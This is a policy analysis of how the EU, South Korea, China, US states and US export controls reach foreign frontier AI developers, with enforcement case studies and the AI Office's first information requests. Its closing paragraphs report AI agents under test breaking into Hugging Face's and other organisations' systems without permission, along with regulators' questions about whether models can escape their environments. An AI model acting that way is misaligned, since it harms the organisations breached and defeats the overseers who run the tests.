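South Korea's strictest duties apply to far fewer models than the EU's. Schwab and colleagues report that they cover only models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, are among the most advanced, and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the Korean rules on advanced models.

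Developers of models that meet all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Other duties apply to more companies, such as telling users when a product relies on generative AI. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it is large enough, for instance with an average of a million Korean users a day.

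The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct or stop a violation. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law's practical force therefore depends on the ministry's orders and on how much a company cares about its standing in Korea.

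### What other middle powers require

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. They read laws, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills, and recorded every provision on any of four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty cover at least three of these subjects, but only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

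Very few binding rules apply to model developers. Only the EU legally requires them to report serious AI incidents, and only the EU and South Korea legally require developers across the economy to assess risks.

The study is less clear about whether developers outside the EU have a binding duty to evaluate their models. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six are binding, and the paper counts two of those, Article 55 of the EU's Act and Article 30 of South Korea's, as duties on the company that built the model. Yet its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers. Article 30 supports the abstract, because it calls only for companies to make an effort to obtain certification for high-impact AI. South Korea's risk-assessment duty is more demanding.

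Australia has 13 instruments containing 45 relevant provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU. The binding ones apply only to particular sectors, such as a standard for online services, and none requires a new model to be tested before it goes on sale. Britain's twelve binding provisions come from statutes on online safety and crime and impose nothing on model developers. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models only when companies agree to submit them.

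Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted stronger bills that would impose mandatory duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026, when the researchers stopped collecting material. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its current form.

The EU covers the researchers' categories best, which is unsurprising because they drew those categories partly from EU law. They also coded what each document requires on paper, which may understate its force. A Japanese expert told them that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and in the United Arab Emirates a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. But this kind of guidance does little to regulate frontier developers, since a Japanese ministry has no such relationship with a laboratory in California.

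### China's rules on foreign services

China's main rules for foreign chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies that develop a model or use it internally without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt.

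Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect users' personal information, label some generated content and prevent output that the government prohibits, including calls to overthrow the socialist system. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. These rules combine consumer protection with political censorship, which shows that a state can use the same legal technique for aims that other states reject.

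If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service. The administration controls the network through which Chinese users would reach the service, so it can enforce the rules without collecting a fine abroad.

The measures have little effect on the leading American developers, which do not offer their models in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies under Chinese control.

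### California, New York and federal pre-emption

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The statute neither expressly covers nor exempts foreign companies, so California could apply it to a Chinese developer that offered such a model to Californians. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only about a thirtieth of the threshold, so that model would not have brought DeepSeek under the law.

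A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model on release. It must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

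New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Legislators amended it to resemble California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

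Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither gives the state a general power to withdraw a model from sale. Their penalties are also far lower than the EU's. They matter to other countries mostly because several leading developers are based in California, where the state can enforce its law and European officials cannot enforce theirs.

Congress could override, or pre-empt, both laws with a federal statute. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The issue was still before Congress in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite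 that part because the wording was "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The state laws remain valid unless Congress or a court intervenes.

### Export controls

Under the United States' foreign direct product rule, American export controls can apply to an item made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools may therefore need an American licence before the factory can sell it to a Chinese AI developer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

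The American government can enforce the rule because companies need continued access to American technology. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million after selling foreign-made drives to Huawei, a Chinese company subject to special restrictions. People who wilfully break the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The Biden administration tried to apply the same technique to AI models. A rule it issued in January 2025 would have placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips covered by American export law. A developer in another country could have needed American permission to transfer its own model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

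On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control order that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable. Both models returned on 1 July. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so a company that cannot check its users' nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the June order as part of a de facto licensing system, although the administration's executive order had disclaimed one.

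China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

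Export controls can take a model away from foreign users, but they don't give those users' governments any say over how a developer builds or tests it. If the United States decided a model was safe enough to export, Australia would still need its own law to require another test.

| Law | What brings a foreign developer in | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum sanction | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
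| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations or after designation | Documentation, copyright policy, EU representative; for systemic risk, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | European Commission, through the AI Office |
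| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Conduct that affects the Korean market or users | AI businesses; more duties from 10^26 operations if two other conditions are met | Notice to users, local representative for large firms, risk assessment for the most advanced models | 30 million won; corrective or stop orders | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China's Interim Measures | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Service providers, including through an API | Content and data rules, labelling, security assessment for some services | Blocking of the foreign service | Cyberspace Administration of China |
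| California's SB 53 | No express clause; likely to apply when a model is offered in California | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York | Developers above similar thresholds | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
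| US export controls | American origin, or use of certain American technology to make an item abroad | Exporters and foreign manufacturers | Obtain a licence for controlled transfers | Heavy fines, prison, loss of American supplies | Commerce Department; Justice Department for crimes |
| China's draft technology list | Receiving listed technology from China | Exporters of 23 listed technologies | Permission for restricted exports; registration in the meantime | Penalties under Chinese trade law | Ministry of Commerce |

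## What makes a foreign developer comply?

A German regulator cannot collect a fine in California, so it depends largely on a Californian developer's wish to keep selling in Germany. The law professor Anu Bradford built her theory of the "Brussels Effect" on this kind of dependence. It describes how EU rules spread abroad through the market, without a treaty or threats against other governments.

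In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) distinguishes two ways EU rules spread abroad. In the de facto form, a company that has adapted to EU rules decides to follow them everywhere. In the de jure form, foreign governments adopt similar laws, often because exporters that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

Bradford sets five conditions for a jurisdiction's rules to spread abroad. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to behave differently in each market. If only this last condition is missing, a regulator can still control what foreign companies do in its own market, but its rules do not spread to other markets.

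### How frontier AI fits the theory

The size of a market matters relative to a company's sales elsewhere. Bradford's counter-example is an EU directive on recycling cars and removing toxic metals from them. It had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Korean and Japanese manufacturers with large European sales adapted to it.

Frontier developers look more like the Korean and Japanese carmakers. In November 2025 Anthropic called Europe, the Middle East and Africa its fastest-growing region, with annualised revenue up more than ninefold in a year, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*. The company did not publish the region's revenue, so it is hard to know how much it would lose by leaving. American developers already do without the mainland Chinese market. A developer short of computing power could also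 redirect it to customers elsewhere, and Bradford expects a market to have less influence over companies that can do this.

Regulatory capacity includes expertise, staff and the power to exclude companies that disobey. EU law grants that power, but the AI Office has been able to use it only since August 2026. Developers also have staff in Europe, which makes enforcement easier. Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) reported that Anthropic had nearly 200 employees across Europe and a regional headquarters in Dublin. South Korea's law also applies to foreign developers, but its tiny fines give them little reason to fear it.

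Bradford expects the strictest rule to prevail, because a company that follows it usually satisfies the laxer ones too. In frontier AI, no jurisdiction is strictest on every point. The EU imposes the broadest duties, but California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which the AI Act does not require. Bradford anticipated this and thought companies unable to separate their markets might end up following a combination of rules stricter than any single jurisdiction's law.

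The fourth condition is that business cannot easily move beyond the regulator's reach. A shipowner can register a ship under another flag, and a bank can move its trading to another city, but an AI customer such as a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart will probably stay there. Because the AI Act applies when a developer enters the EU market, a developer cannot avoid it by moving a training run from Texas to Norway. A multinational with offices in Munich and Chicago could still do part of its work with a model available only in Chicago. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adds that buyers may lose interest if compliance makes a product worse or more expensive. The market would then shrink, and the developer would have less reason to comply.

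### Training happens once, but features can vary

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives several reasons why companies might not vary their conduct by market. Some are legal, since two global companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe. Others are technical, as when engineers build privacy protections into the basic design of a product. Making two versions may also cost more than selling the stricter one everywhere. Some companies also want a single global brand, or do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

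Developers would find it very hard to train a frontier model differently for each market. Suppose EU law requires a developer to leave a French newspaper's articles out of its training data. To keep the articles in the American version, the developer would have to train two models. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", a change so early in development that the company must then maintain two separate lines of technology. Most developers would presumably train one model without the articles for both markets.

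A company can turn filters, labels, age checks and product features on or off according to the country of the user's account, which is much easier than training a different model for each country. Rules on training are therefore likely to spread further across borders than rules on deployment.

Safety testing for one country may or may not protect people in others. If a test for Germany shows that a model can help people break into hospital networks, the finding also applies to the same model in Brazil. The developer could retrain the model, which would protect Brazilians too, or add a filter for German users only.

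### Comply, leave or defy

A simple model shows when a developer would obey. Suppose it earns a profit of *m* in a market before paying for compliance, and compliance costs *c*. If it stays and disobeys, it suffers a loss of *F* with probability *p*. It then has three options:

- Comply, and keep *m* − *c*.
- Leave, and keep nothing.
- Defy the rule, and keep *m* − *pF* on average.

Complying is the best option when *c* is smaller than both *m* and *pF*.

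Suppose the market is worth $500 million to the developer (*m*), compliance costs $50 million (*c*) and the fine is $150 million (*F*). The developer won't leave, because compliance costs much less than the market is worth. But it will comply only if *p* × 150 is more than 50, so the chance of a fine (*p*) must exceed one third, and few regulators catch and punish that large a share of offenders.

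If the regulator also excludes the developer from the market, *F* rises to $650 million, the fine plus the lost profit, and *p* need only exceed 50/650, or about 8%. A regulator that can threaten exclusion can therefore secure compliance with much weaker enforcement.

A regulator is less likely to ban a model than to fine its developer, because a ban also hurts the businesses that use the model. Suppose compliance costs the developer $50 million, the fine is $150 million, and exclusion from the market would cost it $500 million. If the chance of a fine is 20%, the expected fine is $30 million, so the developer gains from complying only if the chance of exclusion exceeds 4%. If the developer knows that the regulator will never ban a popular model, it will disobey, because the expected fine is less than the cost of compliance.

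In this model, training rules can also be too expensive for a developer to accept. A filter for one country might cost $50 million, but a change to training affects the developer's sales everywhere. If the change reduced a worldwide profit of $20 billion by 3%, *c* would be $600 million. That is more than the whole market is worth to the developer, so no fine could make compliance its best choice. Training rules spread widely once a developer accepts them because they change the product in every country, and a developer may refuse them for that reason.

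The calculation leaves out several factors that affect a company's decision. Executives can only guess at *p*, and many would pay to avoid a public fight with a regulator even if the odds favoured them. Business customers may also avoid a supplier whose model could be withdrawn from the market. Slow litigation, however, weakens the incentive to comply, because a developer that is banned after three years in court has earned profits that an immediate ban would have prevented.

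### Fines based on last year's sales

The AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover in the previous financial year, which can be a poor guide to what a fast-growing company can afford.

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with American regulators so it could sell shares. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The highest fine the Commission could impose on Anthropic in 2026 would be about $138 million, which is three percent of its 2025 revenue.

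Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports, from an amended filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum fine would equal 0.8% of that, or some 18 hours of sales.

If a company's revenue grows by a factor of *g* from one year to the next, a cap of 3% of last year's revenue equals 3%/*g* of this year's. For a company whose revenue doubles, the cap is 1.5% of this year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew almost twelvefold between 2024 and 2025, which would bring the cap down to about 0.25%, although the Act's alternative cap of €15 million would have raised it slightly.

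The gap narrows if the Commission waits. Anthropic earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, so the cap for a fine in 2027 will be at least $1 billion. But Anthropic could keep selling in the meantime. Legislators could narrow the gap by basing the cap on the latest twelve months of revenue instead of the last financial year. For now, an order to restrict or withdraw a model is a far bigger threat to a fast-growing developer than a fine.

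### What privacy law changed outside Europe

The best measurements of the de facto Brussels Effect come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018. It covers websites based in the EU, and foreign websites that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It does not cover American websites with American audiences, so any change on those sites might be a Brussels Effect.

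*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Web pages often contact other companies' servers, for instance to load advertisements or count visitors, and can pass on personal data in the process. The paper counted the outside domains each site contacted and how many of them placed a cookie, a small file that can identify a returning visitor. It then estimated the immediate change when the law took effect.

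| Website's location | Audience | Does GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those placing cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites beyond the law's reach changed too, but less than a third as much as European sites with European visitors. The change didn't last. By November 2018 these sites were contacting many more outside domains than they had just before the law took effect. Their use of cookies returned to its earlier level by October, while on sites the law covered, the fall in cookies persisted. Cookie use then fell again on all four kinds of site, around the time that Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies.

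Even the temporary change may not show that companies preferred a single standard. Peukert and colleagues note that companies outside Europe could not be sure whether the law applied to them, because that could depend on a site's language, currency and marketing. Some may have made the change out of caution. Most of the reduction came from less popular websites, so it is harder to predict from these figures how a large AI developer with many lawyers would behave.

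All research on GDPR has a related difficulty. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, points out that a suitable control group is hard to find. Researchers would like to compare European websites with American ones unaffected by the law, but a Brussels Effect would change the American sites too.

A website can treat European visitors differently from others at little cost, so GDPR's record is a better guide to rules on AI features than to rules on training.

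### AI products held back from Europe

Developers have also responded to European law by keeping products out of the EU. *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (Marketplace, October 2026) reported that Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant "dots" had launched in the United States but were largely unavailable in the EU. Marketplace attributes this to several European laws on data protection, platform competition and AI, so the three absences can't all be attributed to the AI Act.

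The best-documented case, Siri, concerns a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open their systems to competitors. In June 2026 Apple announced that regulators had rejected all its proposals for bringing Siri AI to iPhones and iPads under that law (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple argued that it would have to give rival assistants almost unlimited access to users' devices, including their messages, files and purchases. *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* (iDNES.cz) also quotes the reply given to Reuters, that the decision not to launch was Apple's alone.

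Apple varied the availability of Siri AI by both country and device. When it launched in September, iPhone owners could use it in Britain but not in the EU, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. People in the EU could still use it on Mac. Heute's *Apple-KI* explains that the EU treats the iPhone and iPad as dominant products that must open to rivals. As of October, Siri AI was expected to reach those devices in the EU in late March 2027 at the earliest.

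Bradford wrote in 2014 that companies rarely choose to give up the European market, and Apple hasn't given it up. It still sells iPhones there, but without the new assistant. In the model, *m* is then only the extra profit the assistant would bring, which may be small if most customers buy the phone anyway. A company with many products therefore loses far less by refusing a rule than one that sells little besides access to its models. Because Apple refused, the EU has also not yet given European users the choice of assistants it wanted them to have.

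### How a 2022 forecast has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and while the AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively expected both forms of the Brussels Effect for parts of the law. They thought large American companies were especially likely to adopt EU standards abroad for "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. They expected less effect on credit scoring and many government uses, where companies already make different products for different regions.

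Their main prediction remains untested, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They were more tentative about general-purpose models, where they thought developers might build in some EU requirements so that customers could use the models in compliant products, and legislators might add specific duties. Legislators did add them, but it is much harder to show that those duties have changed models worldwide, partly because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law.

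They also doubted that much of the Digital Markets Act would change products outside Europe, because companies could cheaply make separate versions. This side prediction looks right, since Apple has done roughly that with Siri.

The forecast that other governments would copy the EU's rules has been less accurate for frontier models. South Korea has passed a law with some similar duties, but few other governments have done so. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought American rules were unlikely to be stricter than European ones. That holds for most duties, though the American government's order to withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026 went further than anything the EU has done to a frontier model.

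### Obeying the letter of the law

A company can also reduce its costs by arranging its business so that the strictest rules do not apply. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call conduct "avoision" when it obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They look for ways a company could stay outside the AI Act, qualify for its exemptions, or fall into a category with lighter requirements.

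Suppose an American company uses AI to rank German job applicants, and an employee in Chicago reads the ranking and sends only a shortlist to Germany. The company could argue that it sent a human decision, not the output of an AI system. The Act's drafters anticipated attempts to process data abroad for use in Europe, but it is unclear how a court would treat the employee's role.

Yew and colleagues also worry about the exemption for scientific research, since the same team in an AI company may do both research and product development. They compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Because the Act places heavier duties on systems designed for education, a company might also present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model.

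These are mostly predictions. The researchers acknowledge that they found little documented avoidance of the Act, which was still new. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. A frontier developer could easily absorb €400,000, but 17% of the cost of a frontier model could be enough to make it look for legal ways to avoid the Act.

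Some loopholes are of little use to frontier developers. The open-source exemption, for instance, does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer might do better to keep its best model private and sell Europeans what it produces, such as the design for a new drug, although the Commission's non-binding guidelines would probably treat that model as being on the market.

Governments can close such gaps together or separately. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage, where companies exploit differences between countries' rules, and fragmentation, where each country regulates on its own. Lancieri expects some countries with similar interests to agree on common rules, but expects competition over AI to make agreement difficult.

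### When nobody needs the developer

Open-weight models are a more serious problem. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou puts a model's weights online for free, and a company in Stuttgart downloads them and runs the model on its own servers. The AI Act covers such downloads, but if the laboratory has no office, customers or money in Europe, *m* is close to zero and a European fine is almost impossible to collect.

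The laboratory could respond to an order by blocking downloads from Europe, which would cost it nothing. The company in Stuttgart would still have its copy, and anyone with a copy could share it. Some developers of open-weight models also sell API access, so they have European revenue to protect, but even they cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

Rules on deployment lose most of their effect when a model can be downloaded. The developer's filters usually run on its own servers, so a downloaded model comes without them, and users can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. The effects of training rules last longer. If the laboratory left instructions for growing dangerous viruses out of the training data, every copy would lack them until somebody added them back. But Germany, for example, would find training rules the hardest kind to impose on a laboratory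 in Hangzhou.

Germany could still bar the Stuttgart company from using an untested model, or bar German cloud providers from running one. This could work fairly well for large models, since Yew and colleagues note that some open models are too expensive for most companies to run themselves. It would do much less against a criminal who rents computers in another country. Keeping the model from that person would require preventing its release, and only China has the authority to do that when the laboratory is in Hangzhou.

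## What has happened when regulators tried to enforce such laws?

European regulators have spent years pursuing companies with no office or money in Europe. The companies have mostly ignored the fines, although a few orders led them to change their practices. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to reach because they have customers and staff in Europe. The European Commission has begun to question them under the AI Act, but by early December 2026 it had not announced a formal proceeding against either.

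### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a company in New York, has copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social networks. Its software converts each face into a numerical code, so a police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person. Many of the people in the database are European, and Clearview did not ask for their consent.

Five data protection authorities fined the company.

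| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order that came with it |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's fines from the four EU countries total about €96 million, and none of the four authorities has announced a payment. Clearview responded to the Dutch decision that it had no office or customers in the EU, that EU law did not apply to it, and that the fine was unenforceable. It was probably right about the last point, since American courts don't collect foreign fines.

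The authorities also told Clearview to stop collecting photographs of people in their countries and to delete the ones it had. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that the company was ignoring them, and asked Austrian prosecutors to bring a criminal case against Clearview and its managers. The Dutch authority had already said it was investigating whether it could hold the directors personally liable. An executive can ignore a fine on a company with no European assets, but an arrest warrant would make it risky to visit Europe.

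Clearview went to court only in Britain, where data protection law covers a foreign company if its work is related to monitoring the behaviour of people there. In October 2023 a tribunal accepted that Clearview's work met this test but cancelled the fine. By then Clearview was selling only to police and security agencies in other countries, and the tribunal held that British law did not extend to the activities of foreign governments.

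A higher tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025 and ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction. It held that the exclusion protects foreign states, not a private company that sells them a service, and that Clearview was itself monitoring people. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. By then, almost three and a half years after the fine, the regulator had not collected any money.

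People in Illinois got much more out of Clearview. Illinois law lets residents sue a business for taking their biometric data without consent, and American courts could enforce that law against an American company. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses nationwide. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people in a class action a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at an earlier valuation.

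European authorities did have some power over Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using the software. If Clearview now has no customers in the EU, as it claims, regulators have kept the product off the European market. But they have not removed Europeans' faces from the database. A regulator could similarly keep an AI model out of Germany without changing how the developer trains it in Texas.

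### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, the authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

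DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before the order. This made the app harder for new users to get but did not delete copies already on people's phones. The order also had no effect on DeepSeek's open-weight models.

DeepSeek later cooperated with a different Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition authority, which also protects consumers, began investigating whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that its chatbot could make things up. DeepSeek offered to make its warnings clearer and easier to find. The authority made these commitments binding and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case without finding a violation.

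South Korea's privacy regulator got a similar result in less time. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. It appointed a local representative and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed at the end of April.

DeepSeek had little to fear from a fine in Italy or South Korea. It probably cooperated because it wanted users in both countries and the changes, such as a clearer warning, cost almost nothing. Neither regulator asked it to retrain a model or delay a release. These cases therefore do not show that DeepSeek would accept a rule that cost it tens of millions of euros.

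### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has had much less success with 4chan, an American message board with anonymous users. The Online Safety Act applies to foreign websites with a significant number of British users. These websites must assess the risk that people will use them to share illegal material, and those that allow pornography must check users' ages.

In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information, plus £100 for each further day without a response, up to 60 days. In March 2026 it fined the company another £520,000, most of it for the lack of age checks. 4chan's lawyer has said repeatedly that the company will not pay.

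4chan had already sued Ofcom in Washington, DC, in August 2025, together with another forum called Kiwi Farms. The two forums asked the court to declare that Ofcom's demands had no force in the United States, arguing in part that they violated the constitutional protection of free speech. Ofcom argues that it is immune from the suit because it is a public body of a foreign state.

Even if Ofcom wins on immunity, it will still need an American court's help to collect the fine. 4chan is asking for a declaration of what is already true in practice.

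Ofcom's stronger option is to ask a British court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a website, or internet providers to block it. An order like this would not need American cooperation. Blocking 4chan would cut off most British users, but the site would stay the same for everyone else.

The cases against Clearview, DeepSeek and 4chan suggest that a company's size and nationality matter less than whether it wants something the regulator controls. DeepSeek wanted new users in South Korea, and the regulator could block it from gaining them. Clearview and 4chan had little to lose in the countries that fined them. Regulators also did better when they acted through someone in their jurisdiction, such as the Swedish police.

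Companies with large European businesses, such as Google, are in a different position from 4chan, and OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Google. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act. By mid-September Google had stopped favouring its other services in its European search results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The AI Office's first requests

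Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask developers for information and access but could not punish them for refusing. In April that year, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Without that power, the Commission had to negotiate for access, and the talks were slow. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also has no legal power to demand a model, published its own test of Mythos the same month because Anthropic had agreed to give it access.

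Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 employees when its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the unit that uses the new powers has 36 people. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, but the new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

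Even with the extra staff, the AI Office would be far smaller than the companies it supervises. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests went out during the working week. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty companies, as Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations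 à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported, but did not name them.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

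The safety questions covered how developers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how developers monitor use after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the AI Act's panel of independent scientists that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. The guidance goes a little further than the AI Act, which lets a developer do all the testing itself.

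According to Mondaq, the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks about compliance. Developers could therefore avoid a formal request about copyright by cooperating, which gives others a reason to cooperate in future.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a model developer that ignores such a request or gives a false answer. The AI Office has started by requesting information, as Ofcom did with 4chan. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered, but the Commission has not said which of the Chinese companies replied. A Chinese laboratory with no European revenue could ignore the AI Office as easily as 4chan ignored Ofcom.

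The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. In September it was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment. Its own tests would make it less dependent on what developers choose to report, provided it can hire enough people who know how to run them.

### From questions to a formal investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested in the United States broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests. Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

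The companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests about the incidents (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026). The Commission wanted more detail about the attacks and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

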